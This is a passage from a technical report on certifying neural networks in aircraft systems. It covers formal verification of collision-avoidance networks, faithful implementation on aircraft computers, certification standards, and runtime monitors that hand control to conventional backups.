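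Katz and colleagues analysed 45 of these networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Earlier specialised tools had handled a single layer of 10 to 20 ReLU neurons. They used Reluplex to prove several properties, for example that a network never outputs "no conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. Some checks took days and others did not finish.

The same networks are now a routine benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 combinations of a network and one of ten properties. Three tools decided all of them, with a limit of about two minutes per combination. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so the prototype networks violate the intended property in about a quarter of the cases.

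A counterexample shows that a violation can occur, but not how often. Agogino and colleagues describe a tool, SpaceScanner, that calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability of violating a property. A safety assessment could use these bounds if the assumed distribution of inputs matches real encounters.

### Safety nets

Ten properties leave most of the network's behaviour unspecified. The table specifies much more of it, because each entry gives the correct advice. Developers can therefore look for every disagreement between the network and the table and store the correct answers separately, as a safety net. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the situation is not there.

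*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea, and Christensen and colleagues describe how it worked. The researchers divided the situations into 304,000 boxes, each covering a small range of distances, directions and headings. They considered only one pair of aircraft speeds and only encounters with zero seconds left to the closest approach. For each box, they used an abstract interpretation tool to try to prove that all the advice the network could give was consistent with the table. They then ran SMT solvers on the undecided boxes and put any box still without a proof into the safety net.

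The two best networks agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases and took up 122 and 218 megabytes. Their safety nets took up less than 0.2 megabytes. With this design, if a tool cannot prove that a correct box is correct, the false alarm does no harm beyond adding one table entry and using a little more memory.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used a simpler method on HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS (VerticalCAS), which advises climbs and descents. Both are open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. The researchers ran the networks on every combination of input values in the table and stored each combination for which the advice was wrong. They tested the networks on the same data used for training, which would normally invalidate a test but is legitimate here because the data contain every input the networks will ever receive.

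Of the network shapes compared, those with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. Training the networks only to pick the best advice, rather than to reproduce the scores, also helped.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
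| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the combined sizes with the 4,096 MiB (a MiB is about a million bytes) needed for a version of ACAS X based only on tables. By this comparison, HCAS is about 860 times smaller and VCAS about 18 times smaller. The comparison is too favourable because the HCAS and VCAS tables are much smaller than the real system's. HCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second.

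A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the correct advice at each grid point, which would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS at one byte per point. In both cases, the list is smaller than the networks and their safety net combined. An inefficient storage format takes up most of the space in VCAS, and the researchers estimate that a denser one would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. For HCAS, the networks alone are larger than the list.

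The study therefore shows that the method gives correct advice at every grid point, but it does not yet show that the method saves memory. It might save memory for the full ACAS Xu, which would have about 1.2 billion situations, compared with 53,792 for one HCAS network. Compressing the table may also not require neural networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) stores the table as a graph of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches share storage. The graph reproduces the table exactly, and checking a property is a standard operation on it.

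### Agreement between grid points

Aircraft are rarely exactly at a grid point. VCAS has grid points at altitude differences of 100 and 150 feet but none at 120. A network could agree with the table at both points and still give bad advice between them.

Each proof by Damour and colleagues covers every value inside a box, which rules out unchecked behaviour between individual points. The DLR system instead rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, so the network never receives a value in between. This removes the uncertainty about how the network behaves between grid points, but the rounded answer may differ from that of the original system, which interpolates between the scores at neighbouring points.

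Suppose that descending scores 10 at 100 feet and 4 at 150 feet, while climbing scores 9 at both. At 120 feet, the DLR system rounds to 100 feet and advises descending. The original system interpolates, which gives descending a score of 7.6, so it would advise climbing. The two systems give opposite advice at 120 feet even though they agree at every grid point.

Christensen and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the grid and leave continuous regions to future work. Until that work is done, engineers would need separate evidence that rounding is safe, particularly where the grid is coarse. For example, the altitude points in VCAS are 1,000 feet apart above 3,000 feet.

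### Agreement with a table that may be wrong

Showing that the network matches the table verifies the network but does not validate the table. If the table's designers assumed that intruders manoeuvre more gently than they do, the table may advise a turn that comes too late. A network with a safety net would reproduce this advice exactly. The A320's spoilers at Warsaw similarly met a requirement that was wrong.

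The table therefore needs its own evidence, such as simulated encounters, flight trials and proofs about the motion of the aircraft. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) takes the last approach, modelling an encounter as a game between aircraft that move continuously. The work was motivated by the need to verify the ACAS X tables.

### Remaining useful life

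Developers without a complete table can often state some properties the correct function must have. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace explored this in a 2023 project, ForMuLA. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing, from a series of sensor readings. Nobody can write down the right number of hours for every series, but engineers know that more wear should not increase the estimate.

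Cofer lists stability, robustness and monotonicity as the properties checked. Stability means small disturbances around known data do not cause large changes in the output. Cofer uses "robustness" more narrowly than usual, to mean behaviour near the limits of the operational design domain. Monotonicity means the estimate moves in only one direction as a reading rises.

Collins also contributed three such networks to the verification competition. In the robustness questions, between 2 and 16 of the sensor readings change by 5 to 40 per cent. Readings shift by 5 to 20 per cent in the monotonicity questions. Other questions test whether the estimate stays in an expected range when the readings lie within stated limits. In 2026, seven tools decided all 62 questions, proving that the property held in 45 and refuting it in 17.

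Most of these proofs apply only around particular data points. The properties are also weak on their own, since a network that always output "500 hours" would be stable and would never give a higher estimate for a more worn part. Developers still need accuracy tests to rule out such a network. The proofs add assurance against errors that tests could miss, such as a sudden rise in the estimate within a narrow range of vibration.

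Monotonicity also has to be an appropriate requirement for the system. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity properties for the collision-avoidance networks, and four tools refuted every one. These results would be alarming for a wear estimate, but they may not indicate a fault here, because the best turn need not change in one direction as an intruder gets closer.

### How far the tools scale

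Formal verifiers have improved rapidly since Reluplex. In 2023, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* described them as slow and unable to handle realistic aerospace models. In the same year, *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* reported that exact reachability analysis ran out of time on three of the collision-avoidance networks for one property. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the competition, combines straight-line bounds like those in the steering example with repeated splitting. The following table gives its 2026 results.

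| Networks | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (13,000 weights) | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining useful life (60,000 to 262,000 weights) | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier (138 million weights) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers (68,000 to 76,000 weights) | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers trained to make proofs easier | 27 | 11 | 22 |
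| Traffic sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to analyse. The tool handled the largest network in the table easily but often failed on transformers a thousandth of that size. Difficulty also depends on the type of network and on how many neurons can switch on or off within the region being checked, so a huge network may be easy to analyse if only a few pixels change slightly.

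All the image results in the table concern robustness to small changes, and a network can be robust in this way but still perform poorly. The two vision transformers, for example, classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. One of the classifiers trained to make proofs easier gets 84 per cent of images right but is provably robust on only 66 per cent.

The tools make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the thirteen tools for at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Running the network easily exposes a false counterexample, but a false proof may go unnoticed. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200, far more than the winner's 123. ACT may be better at this task, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose false proofs.

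The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant, received no penalties. A record without penalties is encouraging, but certification would need stronger evidence, such as a written proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

### Why perception lacks a specification

The main problem with camera images is stating what to prove, and faster tools would not solve it. A collision-avoidance requirement can begin "if the intruder is more than 55,948 feet away" because distance is one of the inputs. The sign detector's requirement would have to begin "if the image contains a No Entry sign", and nobody can define that in terms of pixel values.

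Engineers can sometimes constrain only a network's output. Agogino and colleagues give the example of TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from images of the runway. Its safety properties require the estimated distance from the centreline to be at most 10 metres and the heading error to be at most 90 degrees. A network that always output zero would satisfy both properties even if the aircraft were rolling off the runway.

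Another approach is to put a generator network in front of the first network. The generator produces an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for other variations in the scene. The combined network then has four inputs with known ranges, so engineers can state a requirement in terms of them. In the 2026 competition, several tools decided all 60 questions about a taxiing network of this kind. Each question was whether the network's steering output stayed close to a simpler, piecewise linear approximation, which engineers can use to analyse the aircraft's motion. The tools proved that it did in 59 cases and refuted it in one.

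These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces a wet runway, the proofs do not apply to wet runways. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require developers to show that the formal model used in verification is valid. For a generator, this means comparing its images with real ones, as is also needed for synthetic test data.

Cofer therefore recommends starting with simple networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs. Cofer expects these networks to be usable up to DAL A, given a full learning assurance process and evidence that rules out unintended behaviour. Networks that process images could first be used for functions whose failure has only minor effects.

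### Tying network features to human concepts

Some researchers look for the missing specification inside the network. Agogino and colleagues describe Prophecy, a tool that records which inner neurons are on or off for many images with the same correct answer. For instance, a pattern shared by many images of the digit 9 may correspond to a loop above a curve. A solver can then try to prove that the network classifies every input producing this pattern as a 9, including images no one has collected.

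The researchers applied the method to TaxiNet. They looked for patterns shared by sequences of images on which the network's outputs were safe, then used a solver to check whether each pattern guaranteed safe outputs. They obtained some proofs, and also counterexamples in which the aircraft could steer off the runway. On the collision-avoidance networks, patterns also helped divide proofs that required a lot of computation into smaller parts that computers could work on in parallel.

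A pattern of neurons means little to a pilot or a certification authority, so the researchers also described TaxiNet's behaviour in terms that people use. According to one rule, the network is correct when the centreline is visible, there is no shadow and the aircraft is in position. Another predicts errors when the centreline is not visible and the aircraft is on the right, heading away. Engineers could compare these rules with the ODD and notice, for example, that it includes no condition about shadows.

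The weak point is the link between a concept, such as a visible centreline, and a pattern. A solver can prove that the pattern leads to a safe output, but only labelled images can show that a visible centreline leads to the pattern. If 98 per cent of images with a visible centreline match the pattern, the proof does not cover the other 2 per cent. The 98 per cent is also an estimate from a sample, and it depends on people agreeing about whether a faded or half-hidden centreline counts as visible.

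## How can one show that the installed system behaves like the verified model?

The tests and proofs described so far apply to a network on its developers' computers. Several tools rewrite that network into the program the aircraft carries, which runs on a different processor and often does the arithmetic with fewer digits. Cima and colleagues therefore distinguish a network as a mathematical function from each implementation of it. If the sign detector finds 91 per cent of signs on a workstation, engineers must either show that the two implementations agree or measure recall again on the aircraft's computer before claiming the same figure for the aircraft.

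### What can change on the way to the aircraft

| Step | What can change | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Export to an exchange format | The meaning of an operation | Comparison of each layer's output before and after |
| Pruning | Answers to rare inputs | Repeat of the tests, condition by condition |
| Reduced number precision | Scores, especially very large or small ones | Largest discrepancy, and tests near decision boundaries |
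| Code generation | Operations that the tool does not support | Review of the code against the exported description |
| Compilation | Order of additions and points of rounding | The same tests on the compiled program |
| Execution | Timing and memory use | Analysis and measurement on the actual processor |
| Integration | The form in which images reach the network | Tests from the camera to the alert |

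Exporting a network can alter it even if its weights stay the same. Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping the largest number in each small block. If the blocks do not fit, the layer pads the border first. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) point out that two popular training frameworks differ here, with Keras padding only the right and bottom edges and PyTorch padding all four.

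Two networks can split the row 5, 1, 2, 8, 3 into blocks of two and output the largest number in each block, yet produce different results because they pad the row differently. With padding on the right, the blocks are (5, 1), (2, 8) and (3, padding), and the output is 5, 8, 3. With padding at both ends, the blocks are (padding, 5), (1, 2) and (8, 3), and the output is 5, 2, 8. Engineers have to add a separate padding step to convert one network into the other correctly.

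A precise exchange format makes such choices visible. Gauffriau and colleagues chose NNEF, which lists every operation and its settings in readable text and defines each operation mathematically. NNEF lacked a formal account of the order in which operations may run, so they added one. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) used the more widely supported ONNX format in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. They found that ONNX omits important details of some operations and does not define what happens when a result is too large for its number format. For example, a signed 8-bit integer cannot exceed 127, so adding 1 to 127 might give −128 on one processor and 127 on another. A working group is preparing a stricter ONNX profile for safety-related uses.

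Code generators also accept only some operations. Valot and colleagues rebuilt one of their networks by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, because none of the generators they considered supported its recurrent layers. Rebuilding a network by hand can introduce new mistakes, which comparison tests then have to catch.

Pruning removes connections or larger parts of a network that contribute little to its output. Cima and colleagues cite an image classifier that needed about 30 per cent fewer calculations after pruning, while its error rate fell from 6.75 to 6.60 per cent. But individual outputs can change even when the average error rate does not. Suppose the sign detector misses 100 of 1,000 test signs both before and after pruning, but 60 of the later misses are new and all 60 images show a low sun. Overall recall is the same, but the detector has become much worse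 at dusk.

Reducing precision saves memory and time by replacing each number with the nearest of a limited set. An 8-bit integer can take 256 values. If a layer's weights lie between −2 and 2, the available values are about 0.016 apart. If one unusual weight widens the range to −20 to 20, they are about 0.16 apart, and a weight of 0.07 rounds to zero.

Engineers often set the ranges for intermediate results by running sample images through the network. If none of the samples shows a low sun, the converted network may cut off the large values that a low sun produces. Engineers therefore need evidence that the samples are representative, as they do for any other dataset. Cima and colleagues recommend pruning and reducing precision during training, so that the final verification covers the altered network.

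The order of additions can change the result. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 101. Compilers and parallel processors may reorder additions for speed, and some processors keep extra digits until they move a result to memory.

### When rounding changes a decision

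Suppose the last step of a sign detector combines two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *p*, measures evidence for a sign, and the second, *q*, measures evidence against one. The network reports a sign if its score is above zero:

$$s = 0.74\,p - 0.52\,q$$

Engineers round the weights to 0.7 and 0.5 to save memory.

| Image | *p* | *q* | Original score | Rounded score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
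| Clear sign | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.510 | 0.480 | Sign in both |
| Faint sign | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.003 | −0.005 | Sign becomes "no sign" |

Rounding shifts the clear sign's score by 0.030 and the faint sign's by only about 0.008, yet only the faint sign's result flips. Whether a discrepancy changes the result depends on the score's distance from the boundary as well as the size of the discrepancy.

For this formula, the discrepancy cannot exceed 0.04, so a decision can flip only if the original score is within 0.04 of zero. Engineers can count the test images with scores in that band. If the original network detects 9,100 of 10,000 signs, and 30 of those detections have scores of 0.04 or less, the rounded network detects at least 9,070, so recall drops from 91 to 90.7 per cent at worst. But if all 30 belong to a group of 200 images taken at dusk, recall at dusk could fall by 15 percentage points,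 so engineers have to count separately for each important condition.

### Exact reproduction or agreement within a tolerance

Gauffriau and colleagues interpreted the draft aviation standard for machine learning as requiring the aircraft's computer to reproduce the trained model's execution exactly. If it does, every property verified on the trained model, including generalisation and robustness, also holds for the installed one. Requiring an exact match also means that even one differing digit reveals an error.

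Valot and colleagues consider this very costly. Engineers would have to reconstruct how one version of a training framework orders and rounds every calculation, and the frameworks change regularly. Some training hardware does not even give identical results each time. They propose a tolerance instead. Let *f* be the correct answer, *f̂*₁ the trained model and *f̂*₂ the installed one. For any input *x*,

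$$|\hat f_2(x)-f(x)| \le |\hat f_1(x)-f(x)| + |\hat f_2(x)-\hat f_1(x)|$$

If the requirement allows an error of 1.0 and the trained model's largest test error is 0.55, the installed model may differ from the trained one by up to 0.45. Engineers can check this difference without knowing the correct outputs, because they compare the two models' outputs with each other.

Valot and colleagues tried the method on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, using 4,288 test inputs. The strictest requirement was a minimum *R*² of 0.83, where *R*² is the share of the variation in true weights that the estimates account for. The trained network achieved 0.841, and they derived a tolerance of 0.008 from these two values.

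That tolerance appears too large. The formula behind it uses the network's average error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. In the worst case, rounding increases the size of every error, so the formula should use the average error size, which is about three times as large here. With the published figures, this reduces the tolerance to about 0.003.

| Number format | Largest discrepancy | Within 0.008? | Within 0.003? |
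|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes | Too close to tell |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No | No |

The correction hardly matters for the embedded version, which agrees with the trained network thousands of times more closely than necessary, but it does matter for anyone who wants to save memory by using 16-bit floating point.

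A tolerance can also conceal mistakes. If 32-bit versions normally agree to within a millionth, a discrepancy of 0.002 probably means there was a conversion error, such as the wrong padding, even though it is within the tolerance. The error might be harmless on the test inputs but serious on others. Engineers can therefore set a much tighter limit for investigating discrepancies than for rejecting the model.

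Both standards of proof also depend on which inputs the engineers compare. Agreement on 4,288 inputs does not prove agreement on all of them. Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of the tolerance to future work, and the formal tools used to verify networks could sometimes provide that proof. A small average discrepancy is even weaker evidence, because two models may agree on 999 inputs and disagree completely on the next.

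Cima and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids much of this difficulty, in which engineers measure performance directly on the installed model and derive the generalisation claim from that result. They would still compare the two models, but mainly to trace and explain differences. However, an aircraft computer may take a long time to process a large test set. Engineers would also have to re-establish robustness claims separately, whereas exact reproduction preserves them.

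### What the software and hardware standards still require

DO-178C still applies to the inference code, the program that runs the network. Even at DAL D, developers must show that the compiled program meets its high-level requirements, handles abnormal inputs such as a blank image, and is compatible with the computer it runs on. At DAL C, they must also show that it meets its low-level requirements. If the trained network serves as those low-level requirements, as Dmitriev and colleagues propose, developers can use back-to-back testing, in which they give the network and the compiled program the same inputs and compare the outputs.

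A reviewer can still trace a loop in the code to the operation it performs in the exported description, but cannot trace individual weights to requirements. The whole network therefore has to be tested against its requirements, and evidence that the test images cover the operational design domain (ODD) has to replace code coverage.

Loading the weights from a separate data file does not avoid the problem. DO-178C allows such files for configuration tables and similar data, but developers must verify all the behaviour the contents produce. Dmitriev and colleagues consider such verification impossible for a large network.

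DO-254, the corresponding standard for electronic hardware, applies when engineers build the network into a programmable or custom chip. The chip's design raises the same problems of traceability and coverage, although neither objective applies at DAL D. A network can fall under both standards if part of it runs as software on a processor and the rest runs on a programmable chip.

AI is making it easier to prove conventional code correct, as Anthropic reported in October 2026. This helps with the inference code but not with the learned function.

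Developers also need to check their tools, because a code generator can insert an error and a program that calculates recall can hide one. Under DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool, which means showing that it is dependable for its purpose, if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output.

Qualifying a training framework is hardly practical. In April 2021, TensorFlow had more than 9,500 C++ source files and 3,000 Python ones, and it often relies on closed-source graphics drivers. Cima and colleagues observe that most performance guarantees depend on the final network and the data, not on how training produced the weights. A fault in the training software may produce a worse network, but a sound test will reveal that.

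This reasoning fails if the same faulty software also calculates the test score. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers to qualify the training environment if they rely on it for certification credit. Recalculating the score with independent software, or on the aircraft's computer, is usually easier.

SAE International and EUROCAE's draft joint standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), would leave DO-178C and DO-254 in place. It describes a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and the processors, memory and sensors supporting it as hardware that can fail at random. The draft extends only to DAL C. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

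### The runway sign classifier

*Runway Sign Classifier* describes a system that its developers first built to DAL D, to show recognised signs to pilots, using the workflow that Dmitriev and colleagues had proposed. The developers then extended the system to DAL C so that it could trigger warnings or automatic braking.

For the extension, they examined 23 additional objectives. They left out planning, source code and other work that they expected conventional methods to cover.

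| How the developers addressed the objectives | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 14 | Reviewing written requirements, testing the networks |
| On the networks instead of the compiled program | 4 | Compliance with low-level requirements, robustness |
| Through the system's architecture | 5 | Traceability, test coverage |

The last figure is overstated, because the detailed analysis relies on the architecture for only four objectives. Ordinary analysis would be enough for the fifth, which concerns how data and control pass between parts of the program, but the developers did not do it.

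The architecture uses two networks with different designs. Different people built them with different languages and training frameworks, using images from two flight simulators. A monitor forwards a detection only if both networks report the same sign in overlapping positions. The developers therefore argue that each network needs only DAL D while the system achieves DAL C.

The monitor requires the area shared by the two boxes around a sign to be at least 0.32 of the total area they cover. Two equal boxes offset by half their width score 0.33, so the monitor would accept them as agreeing. The developers chose the threshold to keep the system's output available more than 95 per cent of the time, rather than basing it on the size of position error that would be unsafe.

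Tags replaced some of the missing traceability by linking each image to written requirements on weather, time of day, airport and distance. These links make the data easier to review. They also expose a possible gap, because the requirements cover only signs 10 to 16 metres away. With the 3-second reaction time and the braking assumed in Pai's analysis, an aircraft would have to taxi at no more than about 9 knots to stop within 16 metres.

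The argument for DAL C depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. The published results show how closely their boxes overlap but not how often both are wrong at once. Both datasets follow the same requirements, so both networks might miss a more distant sign, and the monitor would detect no disagreement. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA will not lower the assurance level of an ML component just because it is part of a larger system, so the agency might not accept the argument.

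The study does not show that an installed classifier works. All the images came from simulators, and the developers did not integrate a camera or test compiled code on an aircraft computer. The study therefore also does not show that the networks meet the system's requirement to run on two different kinds of hardware.

### Timing, memory and processors

Most image networks perform the same number of calculations for every image, which makes their timing easier to predict than that of many programs. But processing time can vary when several programs compete for the same memory. If images arrive every 100 milliseconds, a system that takes 70 milliseconds on average can still drop an image when the previous one takes 130. Engineers therefore need an upper limit on processing time, called the worst-case execution time. Gauffriau and colleagues recommend fixing the order of operations and the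 location of all data in memory beforehand, so that engineers can calculate this limit.

The delay affects safety. In the braking example, twelve images take up 1.1 of the 1.2 seconds available before the pilot must begin to react. If the sixth detection comes in the last image, about 0.1 seconds remain for processing and displaying the alert. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, an aircraft at 30 knots would travel almost 3 metres too far.

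Cima and colleagues estimate that a network examining six 12-megapixel images per second could need around 10 trillion operations per second and 100 million weights. The weights alone would occupy 400 megabytes at 32 bits each, or 100 megabytes at 8 bits each.

When Cima and colleagues did their study in 2020 and 2021, ordinary processors with certification evidence were too slow for such work. Graphics processors were fast enough, but their makers treated much of the internal design as a trade secret. Their software libraries may also choose among several ways of performing an operation, so developers have to fix that choice to keep results and timing stable. Programmable chips give engineers more control but require them to verify the custom circuits. Dmitriev and colleagues consider graphics processors manageable at DAL D, but acknowledge that the processors' many parallel cores are a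 certification challenge.

### Tests with the real camera

Bezzecchi and colleagues write that testing individual items cannot verify that an installed model is faithful to the trained one. Suppose a programmable chip runs the first half of a network and sends its results as integers in units of 0.02, but the processor running the second half reads them in units of 0.01. The complete network would then produce wrong results even though each item passes its own tests.

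Engineers can begin integration testing by feeding recorded camera data into the installed component and comparing its results with the trained model's at each stage. The comparison should include the processing before the network. For example, if the installed software swaps the red and blue channels, a red No Entry sign turns blue, and a test that supplies images already prepared for the network would miss the error.

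The next tests need a real camera, first in a laboratory with known lighting and then on an aircraft taxiing towards real signs. These tests include vibration, reflections in the windscreen, exposure changes and delays on the data link, which tests with recorded or simulated images may omit. Engineers should save the raw images and later run the trained model on them. If the model finds a sign that the installed component missed, the fault probably lies in the conversion or integration. If both miss the sign, they should check the training data, the camera or the ODD.

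A hundred successful approaches to real signs would be good evidence against gross integration faults such as swapped colours. Establishing the component's limit on missed signs takes about 15,000 independent encounters without a failure, so engineers must combine these flights with the larger test set and with evidence that the installed component gives the same outputs on that set as the verified model.

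The results apply to one combination of camera, software and processor. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that under EASA's guidance, a change to the installed platform or its development environment requires an analysis of which assurance objectives developers must reassess. A new compiler version might only require repeating the comparison tests, while a camera with a different colour response could require collecting new images.

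## Can monitors, backup functions and service records make up for missing evidence?

Even a correctly implemented network will eventually get an image wrong, and testing can't always show that such errors are rare enough. Developers can try to make them harmless by adding a second function that detects them. They can also introduce the network gradually and learn from its record in service. Both approaches can make up for some of the missing evidence about the network, but they require evidence about something else.

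### Handing over to a simpler function

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the ML component, and a switch transfers the component's task to a backup when the monitor detects a problem. *GURU* (2026) traces this pattern to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), the report of a project that included aircraft manufacturers, the FAA and NASA, explains how the pattern could apply to aircraft.

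Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A monitor uses satellite positioning to measure the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and if that distance exceeds 3 metres, a switch hands control to a backup program that brakes the aircraft to a stop. The monitor, switch and backup are all conventional, so engineers can develop them under DO-178C and DO-254 without having to explain why the network steered off course.

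The network must not be able to disable its own protection. AVSI therefore recommends that the trusted components control the switch, and that the monitor and backup have sufficiently separate sensors, power and computers.

The pattern works best when a conventional program can check the result. Such a program can determine whether an aircraft has left the centreline, but not whether an image contains a No Entry sign. AVSI acknowledges that this is a problem for many of the new functions that manufacturers want from ML. The safety nets for collision-avoidance networks avoid this problem only because a table already contains the correct advice.

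### What a monitor can watch

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the monitors in the first three rows below. The last row describes what AVSI calls a system-level monitor.

| What it watches | Example for a runway detector | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, compared with the ODD | Is the aircraft within the permitted approach path? | Errors inside the ODD, and conditions the ODD fails to mention |
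| Inputs, compared with the training data | Is the image unusually dark? | Ordinary-looking images that the network gets wrong |
| The model's outputs or internal values | Did the runway jump sideways between two images? | Errors that look like normal answers |
| The aircraft and its surroundings | Does the radio altimeter agree with the estimated height? | Errors that have not yet had a measurable effect |

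An ODD monitor often needs other sensors, because an image may not show the aircraft's position. Its rules can be simple enough to verify by conventional means. Monitors that compare inputs with training data usually learn what is normal from examples, so they raise many of the same questions about evidence as the network does.

### Multiplying the failure probabilities

A monitor can widen the probability budget of an ML component because an undetected failure requires two things to go wrong:

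$$\Pr(\text{undetected failure}) = \Pr(\text{network fails}) \times \Pr(\text{monitor misses it} \mid \text{network fails})$$

Suppose the network fails once in 100 uses and tests suggest that the monitor misses 1 failure in 100. If the monitor's misses are independent of the network's failures, the probability of an undetected failure is 1 in 10,000 per use. But suppose the monitor uses the same camera as the network, and the network mostly fails when the sun is low. If the monitor misses 30 per cent of the network's actual failures, the probability is 0.01 × 0.3, or 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times higher.

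The same calculation shows how much a monitor could relax the limit of 2 unconfirmed signs in 10,000. The network and its counting rule could fail on 2 signs in 100 if the monitor misses 1 per cent of actual failures, but on only about 7 in 10,000 if it misses 30 per cent. Both figures assume that the backup always works.

Giving a monitor separate sensors does not guarantee that it is independent of the network it monitors. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car driven by a network trained with reinforcement learning. The monitor was a conventional program that detected obstacles with a laser scanner and braked in an emergency. They tested five successive versions of the network in 2,400 scenarios each, then replayed the recorded drives with the monitor switched on.

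| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor, normal traffic | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of those crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor, normal traffic | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Crashes per km without the monitor, twice as many vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Crashes per km with the monitor, twice as many vehicles | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Further training made the network safer on its own, but in heavier traffic it made the monitored car less safe. The network had learned to handle many of the situations the monitor could also handle, so a larger share of its remaining failures were also difficult for the monitor. Anyone who assumed the monitor was still as effective would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39 per cent, averaged over all traffic levels.

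The simulated cars crashed far more often than any acceptable vehicle would, and Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that such reversals are common. Still, their result shows that a monitor's measured detection rate may not carry over to a new version of the network.

### Lowering the development assurance level

An architecture can also reduce how rigorously the ML component must be developed. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes the most far-reaching form of this argument, under the general electronics standard IEC 61508. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, developers can treat the ML component as unrelated to safety, and the monitor must instead meet the integrity level originally assigned to that component.

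Aviation practice is more cautious. AVSI expects the monitor's DAL to suit the severity of the monitored function's failure, even if the ML component's DAL is lower. In the steering example, a major failure condition would require a monitor at DAL C. Even then, EASA might not accept the network at DAL D.

The aviation authorities of Brazil, Europe, the United States and Canada have examined how one development mistake can defeat several protections. In their guidance on catastrophic failure conditions, the ANAC-EASA-FAA-TCCA Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, they expect developers both to reduce the number of errors and to design systems that tolerate those that remain. A monitor helps a system tolerate errors, so developers who use one still need to develop the network carefully.

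The guidance distinguishes four kinds of independence, which would require different evidence for the steering example.

| Independence | Possible evidence | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The network follows painted lines, while the monitor checks satellite position | Tolerates a mistake in one function's requirements |
| Item development | Separate teams, tools and data produced the two items | Tolerates a mistake in one item's development |
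| Process | Someone other than the designer checked each item | Reduces the number of mistakes |
| Physical | The two have separate power supplies and locations | Limits damage from events such as fire |

Engineers can use an error fault tree to look for shared mistakes. The top event might be that the aircraft leaves the taxiway without a handover. One branch lists mistakes that could make the network steer wrongly, and the other lists mistakes that could make the monitor miss the wrong steering. If the developers used the same faulty airport map to label the training images and to program the monitor, the map error appears in both branches and can defeat both the network and the monitor.

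These trees contain no probabilities. A calculation such as 1 in 100 times 1 in 100 may therefore support a claim about the QSO, but it does not justify a lower DAL. Lowering the DAL requires an argument about which mistakes the network and the monitor could share.

### What the monitor itself has to show

Developers can measure a monitor's detection rate only on cases where the network fails. The example in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) has 100,000 test images, of which about 200 lead to a safety-related failure. If the monitor detects 85 of these failures, the measured rate is about 43 per cent, but at 99.99 per cent confidence the data support a rate of only about 30 per cent.

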